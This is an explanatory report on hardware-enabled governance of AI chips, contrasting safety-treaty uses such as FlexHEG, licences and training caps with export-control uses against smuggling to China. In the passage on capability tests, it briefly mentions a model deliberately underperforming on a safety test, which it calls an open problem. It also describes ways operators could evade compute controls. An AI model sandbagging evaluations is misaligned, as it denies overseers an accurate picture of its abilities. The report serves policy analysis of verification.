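# Does Hardware-Enabled Governance of AI Chips Serve Safety or Geopolitical Control?

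## Chip-level controls and the dispute over their purpose

Hardware-enabled governance is the use of features inside computer chips to enforce rules about artificial intelligence. The chips are specialised processors that companies install by the thousand in data centres to build and run AI models. A feature might show roughly which country a chip is in, count the work it does, or shut it down when a permission expires. Some researchers and officials want these features for safety, to hold developers in every country to agreed limits on dangerous AI. Others want them for national advantage, to keep advanced chips away from rival states, especially China. The same feature can often serve either purpose, and some engineers who design them have written in support of both.

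### Why chips are easier to govern than software

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for the arithmetic that AI models consist of, such as Nvidia's H100. Most current models are neural networks, which are large collections of adjustable numbers called weights. In a training run, a learning algorithm adjusts the weights using huge amounts of data, on many chips at once, for weeks or months. The processing power this takes is called compute. Engineers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about a month for a run of that size.

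Developers need compute, data, algorithms and skilled people to build a model. The best-known argument for regulating the chips comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. They scored each ingredient, and the finished model, on four properties.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
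|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

A large training run is detectable because it needs thousands of chips in a building that draws a lot of power. Chips are excludable because they are physical objects that a seller can decline to ship, whereas anyone who has an algorithm can copy it for others. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up their performance. Very few firms can make them. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC did about 90 per cent of the contract manufacturing of the most advanced chips, and Samsung did the rest. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Nvidia held over 90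 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip.

Finished models are much harder to control, because running a single copy takes little hardware, and thieves can steal the weights or a developer can publish them. Sastry and colleagues therefore doubted that rules on using models would be enough without rules on training them.

Sastry and colleagues based the scores on their own judgement, and the score for supply chain concentration depends on market facts that may not last. They also conceded that compute is an imperfect means of control, since some narrow but dangerous models need little of it and better algorithms reduce the amount that any given ability requires. The properties scored in the table make chips just as attractive to a government that wants to hold back a competitor as to a safety regulator, and the key firms are in the United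 States and a few of its partners. Sastry and colleagues listed the concentration of power among the risks of their proposal.

### The main features and how far they exist

Location verification checks roughly where a chip is, for instance by timing its replies to servers at known places. Remote attestation is cryptographic proof from a chip of its identity, software or workload. Compute metering counts the operations a chip performs, so that somebody can check or cap the size of a training run. An operating licence is a signed digital permission, valid for a set time or amount of work, without which the chip slows down or stops. An off-switch is the circuitry that stops the chip. FlexHEG, short for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, is a proposed design in which a second processor, inside a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, checks or enforces rules that the parties have agreed on.

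These mechanisms are not equally available, though policy papers often discuss them as if they were. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated twenty of them on a four-point scale from deployable today to speculative. Attestation is the best established. The H100 already carries secret keys from the factory, verifies its firmware when it starts and can issue signed reports about itself, because cloud customers want proof that nobody is reading their data. It also has counters for operations and memory traffic, but Nvidia's engineers meant them for debugging and firmware can access them, so they would be weak evidence against an owner with a reason to cheat. A tamper-resistant meter still needs research and development.

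Location verification is closer. Ansari classed the software version as near-term, and Nvidia, the company best placed to know, seems to agree. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster recalled Nvidia staff telling him that of course they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had earlier called mandatory tracking "potentially infeasible". Nvidia has meanwhile begun some monitoring of its own. Cloud firms in Southeast Asia must join its programme to get official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

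Intel On Demand, a commercial product similar to an operating licence, unlocks processor features for customers who pay. Ansari nevertheless placed hardware-enforced licences, off-switches and FlexHEG in the research-and-development class, which is reserved for plausible ideas that lack working prototypes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which supports a worldwide means of pausing AI training, also treats FlexHEG as conceptual. Ansari concluded from the ratings that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

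### From export rules to treaty proposals

The idea of building enforcement into a product is older than the chip controls. *Digitizing Export Controls*, published in December 2021 by the Washington research institute CSIS, examined hardware and software that would track exported goods and restrict them to authorised users. The idea had an urgent use from 7 October 2022, when the US government restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The month before, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan had called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, justified the restrictions by citing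 China's weapons programmes, the speed and accuracy of its military decisions, and its surveillance of its own citizens. None of these reasons concerned AI systems escaping control or causing accidents.

A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rules and invited proposals for hardware that would make it impossible to combine controlled chips in the numbers needed to train "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern". Chips with such a limit might then be exempt from the controls. In the Bureau's example, up to 256 accelerators could exchange data freely within their group, but traffic into or out of the group could not exceed one gigabyte a second in at least one direction. A buyer could still train small and medium models. The request combined the two purposes by targeting a type of training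 run, as a safety regulator would, while offering an exemption from export rules as the incentive. It did not apply to a laboratory in California using the same chips.

Two think tanks published answers in January 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, named export control enforcement as an especially promising near-term use and listed the enforcement of international AI agreements among later applications. Aarne, Fist and Withers also hoped that smarter chips would spare American firms from ever-broader sales bans. They estimated that leading firms could build adequate security in 18 months to four years, and that the hard part would be protecting against an attacker with physical access to the chip. Ten days later, the RAND Corporation published a working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, with a subtitle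 that repeats the Bureau's request almost word for word. It described a licensing scheme that cuts an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its performance, and a "fixed set" of chips much like the Bureau's own example.

Safety organisations took part in the same consultation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, replied in February. In *FLI Response to Bureau of Industry and Security*, Chaudhry and Klein (2024) argued for technical solutions in hardware and devoted one of their five general comments to the chilling of cooperation between the United States and China.

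*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024) is instead a short memo about multilateral rules and how every major player could be confident that no other could break them. According to the memo, the design would be more precise than export controls alone and would remove the need for chip registries, geolocation and human inspections, though the memo later keeps geolocation as an optional extra. It also says a concerted effort could demonstrate compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, but Ansari's ratings from April 2026 suggest the field missed that date.

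CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (December 2024), another paper focused on export controls, recommended concentrating on measures that could be put in place immediately, such as country-level location verification. The Commerce Department could then make export licences easier to get for chips with this feature.

These writers fall into two overlapping camps. Aarne co-wrote both the first CNAS report and the fullest account of FlexHEG, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). James Petrie, its lead author, had earlier published a design for enforcing export controls. The FlexHEG account concerns treaties between states that fear each other's AI, but Petrie and his colleagues expected the money and the early versions to come from US export controls and from companies anxious to protect their models from theft.

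### Intention, capability and effect

People concerned with safety see the danger in certain AI systems, whoever builds them, so they think a limit on training is worth having only if it reaches every developer who could cross it. Those concerned with national advantage see the danger in certain owners and judge a control by whether it keeps chips from those owners. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from a Georgetown University research centre, accordingly judges location verification by its value for enforcing export controls. If an American company were preparing a reckless training run on chips it bought lawfully, and a Chinese university were studying crop diseases on smuggled ones, a safety regulator would want to stop the company and might have little interest in the university. An export official would have the opposite priorities. Both would worry about a terrorist group with a warehouse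 of stolen chips, and many people hold both concerns.

People debating hardware-enabled governance tend to conflate three questions that require different evidence: what its advocates intend, what the chip features can do, and what the features would do once deployed under existing law and politics.

Readers have to infer people's intentions from what they write, and people write for an audience. An expert answering a consultation on export controls will discuss export controls, whatever else he or she hopes the hardware might do one day. The order in which CNAS lists the applications is some evidence of its priorities, but one would also expect that order in advice to the US government.

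The same chip-level control can serve different purposes, as the operating licence shows. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licence as a small file containing a chip's identity number, a serial number for the licence itself, an allowance of clock cycles and a regulator's digital signature. When the chip starts, it checks that the identity number is its own, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature is genuine. It then counts down the allowance and halts at zero. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at one to two billion cycles a second would use up in roughly six to twelve days. A regulator could withhold the next file because smugglers had taken the chip to a forbidden country, or because a new model had shown dangerous abilities. The chip would stop in the same way in both situations,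 and Petrie proposed the design for both.

The feature is still not perfectly neutral. Petrie chose clock cycles because the immediate goal was to enable or disable whole chips, without finer control over their use. Such a licence would apply equally to a dangerous training run and a weather simulation. It would suit an export agency well and could support an emergency halt, but a treaty that capped the size of training runs would need finer control.

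The features' practical effects would depend on who holds the signing keys and whom the law obliges to use the chips. Petrie left the choice of regulator open and suggested that several might have to sign each licence. Under FlexHEG, anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set the rules. The same hardware could support all of these arrangements, with very different consequences for the people subject to them.

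At the end of 2026, the law does far more to restrict chip exports than to govern AI training. Export controls are in force, but no treaty caps training runs, and in January 2025 the White House revoked the executive order that had required American developers to report their largest ones. Congress is debating the Chip Security Act, which aims to detect the diversion of exported chips. The Act may be added to the annual defence bill, and on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of bills to tighten controls on chip sales to China. If location verification became compulsory under these conditions, it would first be used to enforce controls against China, even if its engineers had all intended it for a safety treaty.

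Chip controls introduced for one purpose can later serve another. CNAS pointed out that governments could require the security features now and leave them unused until a new danger required them, and the path that Petrie and colleagues sketched from export rules to international governance relies on the same possibility. But whichever government can activate the features could use them against whatever it later decides to call a danger. Petrie and colleagues accepted that such a global regime would have "significant potential for abuse". Their main remedy was to require several major states to approve every rule, which presupposes that those states have already agreed to share control of the chips.

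## The case for safety: enforcing limits on AI training

The safety argument for chip controls starts with why rival states might agree to share control of their chips. Suppose the US and Chinese governments both came to believe that the next generation of AI models could escape human control. Each would be better off if both stopped training larger models. But a government that stopped alone would leave the danger in place and give its rival the lead, so neither would stop unless it could tell that the other had stopped too. Companies also face this assurance problem, since a developer that delays a model for safety testing may lose customers to one that does not. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that suspicion alone can start a race, because developers who think their competitors are breaking a rule fear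 falling behind if they follow it.

The faster a cheat could get ahead, the better the assurance has to be. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower initially owes 81 per cent of its progress to ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader halts, that help fades as the gap closes, and the follower needs 12 months of secret work to catch up, so the leader has about a year to notice and respond. But both countries keep building data centres during the pause, and Gan assumed that compute doubles every six months, so a secret run that starts later goes faster. By month 24 the follower could catch up in 5.7 months. On the model's assumptions about costs and payoffs, the agreement stops being worth keeping once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens after about 19 months. If monitoring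 cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, but if it cost twice as much, the two countries could not sustain one.

The months depend on payoffs that Gan assumed and a pace of AI progress taken from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, so they are not forecasts. That group proposes a five-year pause, far longer than any of these cases would support. Mutual racing also remains a possible outcome of the model, no matter how cheap monitoring is. Still, the core of the safety case is that governments can sustain more agreements when they can detect breaches more cheaply and quickly.

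Petrie and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a simpler model. In their model, an agreement is stable if others detect cheating early enough to limit the cheat's chance of winning the race to 75 per cent or less, if uncoordinated development carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and if victory is no more than about 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power. Rough arithmetic shows why the limit is near 1.5. If the existing balance is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0, a government that cheats can expect 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is barely more than it gets by keeping the agreement. A government that valued victory at three times the existing balance would expect about 2, and would cheat.

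Inspectors could provide some assurance, but an inspector who sees enough of a training run to check it may also see enough to copy it. In principle, a neutral body could inspect the runs and report only whether each side had complied. Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely hard to find one that all the major powers would trust with such access, so they propose using hardware as the neutral party instead.

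### How FlexHEG would check and enforce a rule

The central component of FlexHEG is the guarantee processor, the second chip in the sealed enclosure. Its design would be public, so engineers from every participating state could examine it and compare it with finished processors picked at random. If two blocs still distrusted each other's engineers, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors gave different results.

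Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favour putting the guarantee processor on the only path by which data and instructions enter the AI chip. From there it can observe which other chips are exchanging data with its own. These connections help show whether the chip is part of a giant training run or a small job, since it does much the same matrix multiplication in both. The processor could also read the AI chip's memory, the programs it receives, its built-in counters and its power consumption. To falsify the record, an owner would have to make all of these agree.

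In the most ambitious version, the developer's software would report each operation as the chip performed it, and the guarantee processor would repeat a random sample to check the results. The processors on different chips would combine their records and sign a statement such as "this model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train". The advantage over a human inspector is that the weights, the training data and the exact number of operations would stay secret.

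If the states want to enforce limits as well as verify them, they load a ruleset, which is software on the guarantee processor. The manufacturer installs the first version. After that, the processor accepts a new version only if enough parties on a fixed list have digitally signed it. Suppose five governments hold keys and four must sign. Each government reviews the proposed update and, if it approves, signs a cryptographic fingerprint of it. The processor computes the fingerprint of the file it receives and installs the file only if at least four governments have validly signed that fingerprint. The states could require a simple majority to change a cap within an agreed range and a supermajority to replace the whole system.

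An owner who disliked a new rule might never install it. Petrie and Aarne would therefore tie updates to operating licences. Each licence would specify the oldest ruleset still allowed. The chip would stop working if its ruleset were older than that, or if it had run too long without a licence. The owner could transfer updates and licences to the chip by any means, so it would not need an internet connection.

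If somebody broke into the enclosure, sensors would make the device erase its secret keys, so it could no longer sign a believable report. The system could also permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely. States that only wanted to verify each other's statements could use a simpler enclosure that shows whether anyone has opened it. Enforcement needs the stronger enclosure, because an owner who has decided to break an agreement openly does not mind leaving evidence.

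Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that enforcement would help where verification fails, because verification deters only people who fear the consequences of exposure. A terrorist group does not fear them, and a government might let chips "go missing" and deny knowing about them. Chips with an enforced ruleset would still block a forbidden training run after being smuggled beyond any regulator's reach.

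### An off-switch in thousands of pieces

FlexHEG relies heavily on one processor and one enclosure, which gives an attacker an obvious target. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposed a simpler control spread across the AI chip itself. The chip would contain thousands of small circuits, which Petrie calls security blocks. Each would hold its own usage allowance and perform a minor but essential task, such as routing data in one of two directions.

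The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on, so a thief who unplugs a chip loses any allowance that remained. To raise the allowance, the block generates a random number, which the owner passes to whoever authorises use of the chip. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The block then checks the signature, counts down the allowance and stops at zero, as in Petrie's 2024 design, but it counts operations instead of clock cycles. Old licences can't be reused because the number is new each time.

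The design requires chips to receive regular permission to keep running because a stop signal can't reliably reach a chip that is offline in an unknown location. An attacker usually needs to succeed only once to breach a computer system, but here would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. At about 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use roughly half a per cent of an H100's transistors.

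Petrie weighs these strengths against several practical problems. Nvidia or another leading designer would need substantial effort to build the blocks into its chips, and a flaw in them could halt legitimate work. Each licence request would send about 10 kilobytes out of the data centre, which may worry owners who isolate their machines to prevent leaks. Like the 2024 design, Petrie's lacks licences for particular models or tasks, which Petrie suggests for future research.

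### A worked example of a training cap

Suppose a group of states agreed to cap training runs at 10^26 operations. An H100-class chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so a run at the cap would take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer with 100,000 chips would reach the cap in 29 days.

Each chip's share of the cap is 10^21 operations. A licensing body could license these operations in weekly instalments of about 2.4 × 10^20, enough for seven days of continuous work. After four instalments, the cluster would have used 97 per cent of the cap. The fifth licence would cover only the remainder, and the chips would stop about 22 hours later. The developer could continue only if the states approved a larger run.

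A meter that counted clock cycles, like the one in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, would be less exact. An H100 can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. A regulator who assumed that rate as a precaution would halt an ordinary run after it had performed only about 40 per cent of the operations allowed under the cap.

A bigger problem is that separate allowances do not show whether 100,000 chips are training one model or a thousand small ones, and a developer could divide a forbidden run among several data centres that each stayed within quota. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes tamper-proof caps that would halt a run just before its limit, but lists such task-splitting as a remaining risk. Because the cap applies to a model, the system has to add up the work of every chip used to train it.

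Petrie and Aarne worked out how guarantee processors could do this. Each processor keeps a list of contributing chips, with an operation count for each, and sends the list with any data that leaves its own chip. The receiving processor adds any chips missing from its own list and keeps the higher count for chips already on it. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the messages carried only totals, A's processor would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, it finds 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. An entry needs about 28 bytes, so the list for 100,000 chips would take about three megabytes, a trivial amount compared with the data such chips exchange. The processors would halt the run when the entries added up to 10^26 operations, however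 many buildings the chips were in.

The count also has to include earlier runs, because a developer could stop just below the cap, save the weights and load them into a supposedly new run as if they were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor should vouch for large amounts of outside data, for example by confirming that people produced it. This would be difficult now that developers train on so much machine-written text. The alternative is to delay unexplained data. With a three-month delay, they calculate, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 operations by restarting from saved weights. An uninterrupted run of that size on 100,000 chips would take less than ten months. The delay would give other states much longer to notice evasion, though it would still be possible.

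### What the proposals would enforce

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI or for ways to verify them. Four would forbid training above a specified cap. The lowest cap is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft treaty, and the highest is in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, two plans published the same year. The chip-days below assume the same chip speed as the worked example.

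| Cap on one run (operations) | Proposal | Chip-days | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | *An International Agreement* | 29,000 | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 290,000 | 2.9 days |
| 10^27 | *A Narrow Path*; *Keep the Future Human* | 29 million | 290 days |

The caps differ by a factor of a thousand, and better algorithms will change how much protection each one gives. The draft treaty would also require monitoring of training runs above 10^22 operations, a threshold that 16 H100s could reach in 18 days. This rule would apply to university laboratories as well as the largest companies.

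A cap treats all large models alike, but FlexHEG could make permission to train depend on what a model can do. The chips would require a safety test at regular intervals and stop the training if the developer skipped one or the model showed a forbidden ability. The developer would not see the questions, and the tester would not see the weights. Engineers have already prototyped this arrangement on existing hardware. The hardware can prove that a test took place, but it can't ensure that the test is a good one. A developer could train a model to do badly on the test on purpose, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this "a very difficult open problem".

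To pause training, the licensing body would stop renewing licences for large runs. The speed of the pause would depend on how long each licence lasts. Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example of the interval between compulsory updates. With licences of that length, a developer with 100,000 chips could finish three runs of 10^26 operations after the order to pause. If licences lasted only a few days, most such runs would stop partway. A plain off-switch would shut down the chips that run existing models for customers, whereas FlexHEG could allow approved work of that kind to continue.

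Governments wary of a central licensing body could use what Petrie and colleagues call binding commitments. Each would set its own chips to obey a cap for a fixed period and could not cancel it. If each government promised to renew well before the period ended, a failure to renew would give the others advance warning.

Some agreements would require proof that a training run did not happen. Operators could provide it through compute accounting, which means showing that their chips spent so much time on permitted work that too little remained for a forbidden run. The lower the cap on training compute, the more complete the records must be. In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips provide 3 million chip-days. A run of 10^26 operations would use nearly all of them, so records covering even a tenth of that time would rule it out. A run of 10^24 operations would use only 1 per cent, so the records would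 have to cover more than 99 per cent. Unexplained time also adds up, because a developer could spread a secret run over many months.

### Verification without special chips

The fullest survey of such methods is *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. It assumes that governments strongly want an agreement and that well-resourced states will try to cheat. To check an operator's records, Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, though they admit that such a facility is "a tall order". They are more optimistic about limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips, as the Bureau of Industry and Security suggested in 2023. A group of 128 chips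 would have enough outside bandwidth to send and receive text, but too little for the constant exchange of updates in a large training run.

Scher and Thiergart also thought engineers could probably design and test one form of FlexHEG in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. But the vast majority of methods in their survey needed years of research. They remained hopeful mainly because physical access can often replace technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras as soon as governments let them in.

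This supports verification in general more than it supports chip features. *How to Catch a GPU* gives a similar impression, since seven of the eight proposals it compares include on-site inspectors, four include kill-switches and three include firmware licences. Chip features would add privacy and lower running costs. Koopmanschap and Barten expect reliable automatic checks to let permitted work continue with fewer inspectors, which would make an agreement easier for governments to accept. Petrie and colleagues concede that FlexHEG may be unnecessary if the main states trust each other enough to accept simpler and less private methods.

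Features built into monitored chips cannot restrain unmonitored ones. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. Chip features help mostly with the first task, and hidden chips are the most likely point of failure. Satellites can identify a data centre of about 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment, unless someone has disguised it. A data centre with 1,000 chips looks like a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure comes from one study of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better.

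In the worked example, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need 290 days to complete a run of 10^26 operations, and governments might find it in that time. The same chips would complete a run of 10^24 in three days. So the strictest caps, which would offer the most protection if everyone obeyed them, are also the easiest to break in secret. Older chips lose their value for the most advanced work 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation launches, according to an estimate cited by Petrie and Aarne. If every new chip carried the controls, the hidden stock would therefore matter less each year, at least for caps near the frontier.

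### Readiness and sovereignty

The FlexHEG designers wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build before 2030. By their own estimates, controls built into the AI chips would miss that date. Manufacturers would need one to four years to change their designs, and older chips would then take years to lose their importance, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work. Only devices added to existing machines might be ready sooner. Petrie and Aarne thought these could take two to four years if integration went smoothly, but an attacker could separate them from the chip more easily.

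A more serious doubt is whether the controls can withstand attack, because the safety case concerns agreements between states, and states are the most capable attackers. Petrie and Aarne accept that a state could probably break the best enclosures now available. Petrie designed the off-switch mainly against a secret non-state project with a billion dollars, and treated an attack by a state as the more ambitious case. An agreement could still work if the controls on some chips were defeated. To train a model using 10^26 operations within a year, a cheating state would have to defeat the controls on about 8,000 H100s and keep the other parties from noticing. Whether it could afford to do so depends on the cost of breaking each device, which Petrie and Aarne found hard to estimate.

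The designers have also scaled back their privacy goals. David Dalrymple, who originated FlexHEG, imagined chips that would apply the agreed rules without reporting anything to anyone. He and the other designers now consider this infeasible for early versions. Nobody could justify trusting an untested device that much, so these versions would still need the registries and occasional inspections that the plan in the 2024 memo was meant to avoid.

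Rules that bind governments raise the question of sovereignty. Suppose two rival governments hold the keys for licensing chips. If either can license its own chips, the system restrains neither, but if every licence needs both signatures, each government can shut down much of the other's AI industry by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie include such a mutual veto among their options because it would give a lagging state leverage to slow the leader or obtain a share of its technology. That same leverage could discourage the leader from joining.

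One safeguard would be a minimum set of permitted uses that nobody could revoke. But if someone later found a flaw in it, nobody could force owners to install a fix. A state that makes its own chips could also leave the agreement gradually by producing new ones without the controls. Koopmanschap and Barten left sovereignty out of their assessment but warned that it might defeat an agreement before any technical limit did.

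Petrie and colleagues suspect that a binding ruleset would be less stable than an agreement based on verification. To preserve the spirit of Dalrymple's idea, they lean towards chips that only verify, perhaps with voluntary commitments. Nobody could force these chips to accept an update. They could show each government whether the other had kept its promise. The remedy for a breach would be sanctions or other pressure, as with older arms-control treaties.

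## The case for national advantage: keeping chips from rivals

Such a treaty would have to wait for governments to agree, but export controls are already law. People who want the United States to stay ahead of China see chip features as a way to make those controls work, and many openly describe the aim as winning a race. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, an article from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) argued that computing power decides who wins, because the country with the best processors can train the best models.

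The argument depends on China's shortage of chips. In *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, the CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, says the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China has 15 per cent. The fund put Huawei's output at only 200,000 AI chips a year, when Chinese companies wanted an estimated 1.8 million of one Nvidia model, the H20. Stopping smugglers would achieve little if China could make all the chips it wanted, but while it can't, each diverted shipment narrows the American lead. The fund also objects to the Chinese state's uses of American technology, which include simulating hypersonic missiles and tracking Uyghurs.

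People can accept all this without believing that an AI system might ever escape human control. Some of them also think that a lead would give a country time to make AI safe, but the case for enforcing export controls does not depend on that belief.

### Paper licences and shell companies

To sell a controlled chip abroad, an exporter tells the Bureau of Industry and Security who the buyer is and what the chip is for. After the sale, the Bureau relies mostly on documents and occasional visits. Nvidia sells some chips directly, but others pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before reaching a data centre. As Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Nvidia and the server manufacturers are not liable for a later resale unless they knew the reseller meant to divert the chips. They may not ignore warning signs, but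 they have no general duty to track each chip. American law also binds foreign resellers, though officials may need another government's help to see their records.

Smugglers exploit these gaps. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald describes the usual method: a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another permitted country imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Chinese sellers have told reporters they label shipments as tea or toys, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025).

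The Bureau has little money to investigate. CNAS put the Bureau's annual enforcement budget at about $55 million and the likely profits from just three reported smuggling cases at $140 million. The White House has since asked Congress to raise the Bureau's whole budget to $450 million for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough. They therefore favour checks that private companies can carry out without many more government staff.

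### How many chips get through

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China. CNAS's median estimate for 2024 alone was 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The most recent estimate, in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, covers the period up to the end of 2025. It is in H100-equivalents, so a newer chip counts as more than one H100. The median is 660,000, which would be about a third of all the AI compute in China, and the 90 per cent confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

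Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. For the first estimate, on the supply side, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the amount each might handle, which gave a median of 700,000.

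The range is wide mainly because Epoch had to guess what share of smuggling investigators detect, and allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. The count of known cases is also fragile, because two of them, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of it. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia could find about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 may or may not be in China. The agreement between Epoch and CNAS is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch based much of its second method on the CNAS model.

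Customs records provide a more independent clue that chips are being smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Trade figures between countries often disagree for innocent reasons, but smuggling would also produce this pattern, because a smuggler has to hide the shipment from the Malaysian authorities but not in China, where selling the chips is legal.

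### The Super Micro case

On 19 March 2026, American prosecutors announced charges against three men: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server manufacturer Super Micro; a manager in its Taiwan office; and an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that they directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and that the company had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the company bought, though supporters of tracking often cite it as the value of the smuggled goods. The firmest figure for diversion is at least $510 million between late April and mid-May 2025.

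Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, held up shipments and began audits. According to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment alleges that the defendants got the holds lifted, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, helped forge leases for data-centre space and filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, a security camera filmed the broker and an associate using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and moving them to the dummies.

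The law presumes the defendants innocent, and Super Micro, which prosecutors did not charge, says the men deceived it too. If the allegations are true, the case shows that inspectors learn little from a serial number sticker, because a dummy server can carry any number. A digital signature would be better evidence because a dummy can't produce one from a key inside a real chip. A week after the indictment, Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the case had given new urgency to the Chip Security Act.

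### How a chip can prove where it is

GPS is a poor way to find an AI chip. The signals often fail to get through the walls of a data centre, and researchers have built a device that fakes them for about $200. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends measuring how quickly the chip can answer a message. The check has five steps:

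1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark verifies the signature, which shows that the reply came from that particular chip, and records how long the exchange took.
4. The landmark halves this time and multiplies it by 200 kilometres per millisecond, the approximate speed of light in optical fibre. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
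5. Other landmarks repeat the measurement. Each result draws a circle on the map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

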